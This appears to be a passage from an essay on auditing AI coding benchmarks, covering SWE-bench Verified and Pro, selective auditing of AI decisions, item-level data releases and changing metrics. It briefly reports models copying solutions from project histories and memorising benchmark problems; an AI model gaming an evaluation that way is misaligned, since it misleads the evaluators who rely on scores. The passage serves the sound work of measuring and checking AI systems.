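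OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about ten months before the benchmark's retirement, so an audit of the problems o3 kept failing was possible from that point. In July 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues used older versions of SWE-bench for their partly fictional sample retirement reports. By then an evaluator had good reason to begin an audit and lower the benchmark's weight, but probably not to discard it. METR's direct check with project maintainers needed only four reviewers.

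OpenAI's next choice shows why a replacement needs the same scrutiny. In February 2026 it recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding fewer leaked answers there, but it reported no audit of Pro's tests. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

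A small audit before the recommendation would probably have revealed the problem. If 30% of tasks are broken, a random sample of 50 would typically contain about 15 broken ones, giving a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Even 18% is a poor result for a benchmark meant to replace one with faulty tests.

Other organisations kept using SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened it for problems that its Opus 4.7 model seemed to have memorised and left them out of its headline score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives results on 484 of the problems. Both approaches are reasonable for a metric given less weight, since OpenAI objected to judging the strongest models by it.

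### Spending a small budget of direct checks

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to choose which of an AI system's decisions an expert should review. An evaluator can apply the method to a metric by treating each passing grade as a decision that may be wrong.

Each decision comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The expert reviews every decision below a threshold and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. Whenever a review finds an error, the threshold changes by

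η(1 − π − α)/π.

Here π is the probability that the expert reviews that decision, α is the share of errors that the evaluator is willing to miss, and η sets the step size. Suppose α is 10%, the spot-check rate is 5% and η is 0.01. An error found below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.001. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.17, because it represents about 20 errors among decisions that mostly go unreviewed.

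The method works even if the confidence scores are poor, though the expert then has to review more. But its guarantee is useful only when there are many errors. The expected share that escapes differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. With the values above, 1,200 errors keep the expected share within 10 points of the target, but with a few dozen the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right, which was not true of METR's maintainers.

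They tested three versions on 7,040 model responses to unsafe requests, using confidence scores from an automated judge and treating human ratings as correct. All three versions had error rates close to the target. On a smaller set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three slightly exceeded the target.

The evaluator also has to correct the results for how they chose the cases. Suppose 1,000 pieces of code pass a benchmark's tests and the evaluator can review only 145 of them. They review the 100 pieces they trust least and find 60 bad ones, then review a random 45 of the other 900 and find 5. Of the reviewed pieces, 45% are bad, but that overstates the overall rate because the evaluator chose most of them expecting problems. Each piece in the random sample stands for 20 of the 900, so the corrected estimate is 60 + 5 × 20 = 160 bad pieces, or 16%.

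This way of dividing the budget is good for catching bad code but not for estimating how much bad code there is. The estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 3 for a simple random sample of 145. Reviewing about 20 of the doubtful pieces and 125 of the rest would lower the standard error to about 2.5. An evaluator who wants to know whether a weight is still right should therefore spend most of the budget on random checks.

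Evaluators can't correct for cases that had no chance of review. OpenAI's engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so their audit can't show how many of the other 362 were faulty. They were also unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, because models usually pass those. Reviewing a random sample of 36 from the 362 would have given a rough estimate of how many were faulty.

### Releasing results for each item

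OpenAI published the share of faulty problems in both benchmarks but not a label for every problem, so outsiders can't remove the faulty problems and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, and nobody outside the company can check either figure.

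*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish each model's response and score on each item, along with the test conditions. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

With each model's result on every item, anyone can calculate an item's discrimination, which is the correlation across models between success on that item and the score on all the others. It was 0.84 for one MMLU question but near zero or negative for others, so strong models did no better on those than weak ones. Low discrimination may mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, but an item that every model gets right also has no discrimination.

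Item data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, gives a few facts about which animals fear which, then asks what a particular animal is afraid of. When researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the correct answers, with nearly all the "wolf" items in one group and all the "sheep" items in another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not only on deduction.

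One objection to publishing items is that it helps developers train on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that evaluators can keep some items private or publish them after a delay, and that a public record of items makes it easier to filter them out of training data. However, that record would help only developers who want to filter. For a benchmark still in use, a safer compromise would be to publish passes and failures by item number without the text. Outsiders could still calculate each item's discrimination and drop faulty items from old scores. This would take little extra work because the evaluator has already collected the responses.

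### What can be repaired

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the research into unequal test preparation, has written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view that benchmarking is broken but fixable. He explains his reasoning in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than their scores. The ImageNet ranking stayed the same when researchers retrained the main image-recognition architectures on a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size.

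Hardt recommends equal preparation for language models, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested. It can correct rankings but not scores, so a buyer who needs to know whether a system is good enough still has to check it directly.

Hardt is less hopeful about other repairs. A ranking that combines many varied tasks becomes sensitive to irrelevant changes, so adding a few weak models can reorder the strongest. An evaluator who sees the order change should therefore check whether the list of models changed too. Benchmarks that add harder questions as models improve may not work either. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that their progress can stall after a few rounds.

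For frontier models, using other models as judges saves less than it seems to. If the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction improves precision no more than doubling the number of human labels would. An evaluator with 145 direct checks could then get at most the precision of 290, however many answers the judge marks. The savings Landesberg and Narayan reported depend on the trusted judgements being better than the cheap ones.

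### The price of changing a metric

Every change of metric makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose a model solves 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Removing the 82 raises its score from 80% to 88%, although the model hasn't changed. Changes to the test setup have a similar effect. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026, so the upgrade may explain part of any difference between scores from before and after it.

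Frequent changes to metrics can also leave evaluators with too few past cases to calculate weights. A team that needs 100 cases may never collect them if it replaces its benchmark every year. And a developer that can change metrics whenever it likes can drop the ones on which it trails its competitors. San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting outside bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, publish lists of retired benchmarks, give their reasons, and allow appeals.

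An evaluator can limit the loss by numbering each version of a benchmark and running the old and new versions on the same models. The best time to run both is before retiring the old version, while the older models are still available. An evaluator who has kept results for each item can also rescore past models on the items that remain.

A team that only compares this month's models loses little by switching to a new benchmark. A team loses more if it forecasts progress or has a policy threshold set in points on the old benchmark. It can keep running the old benchmark, without giving it any weight in decisions, until the new one has a history of results.
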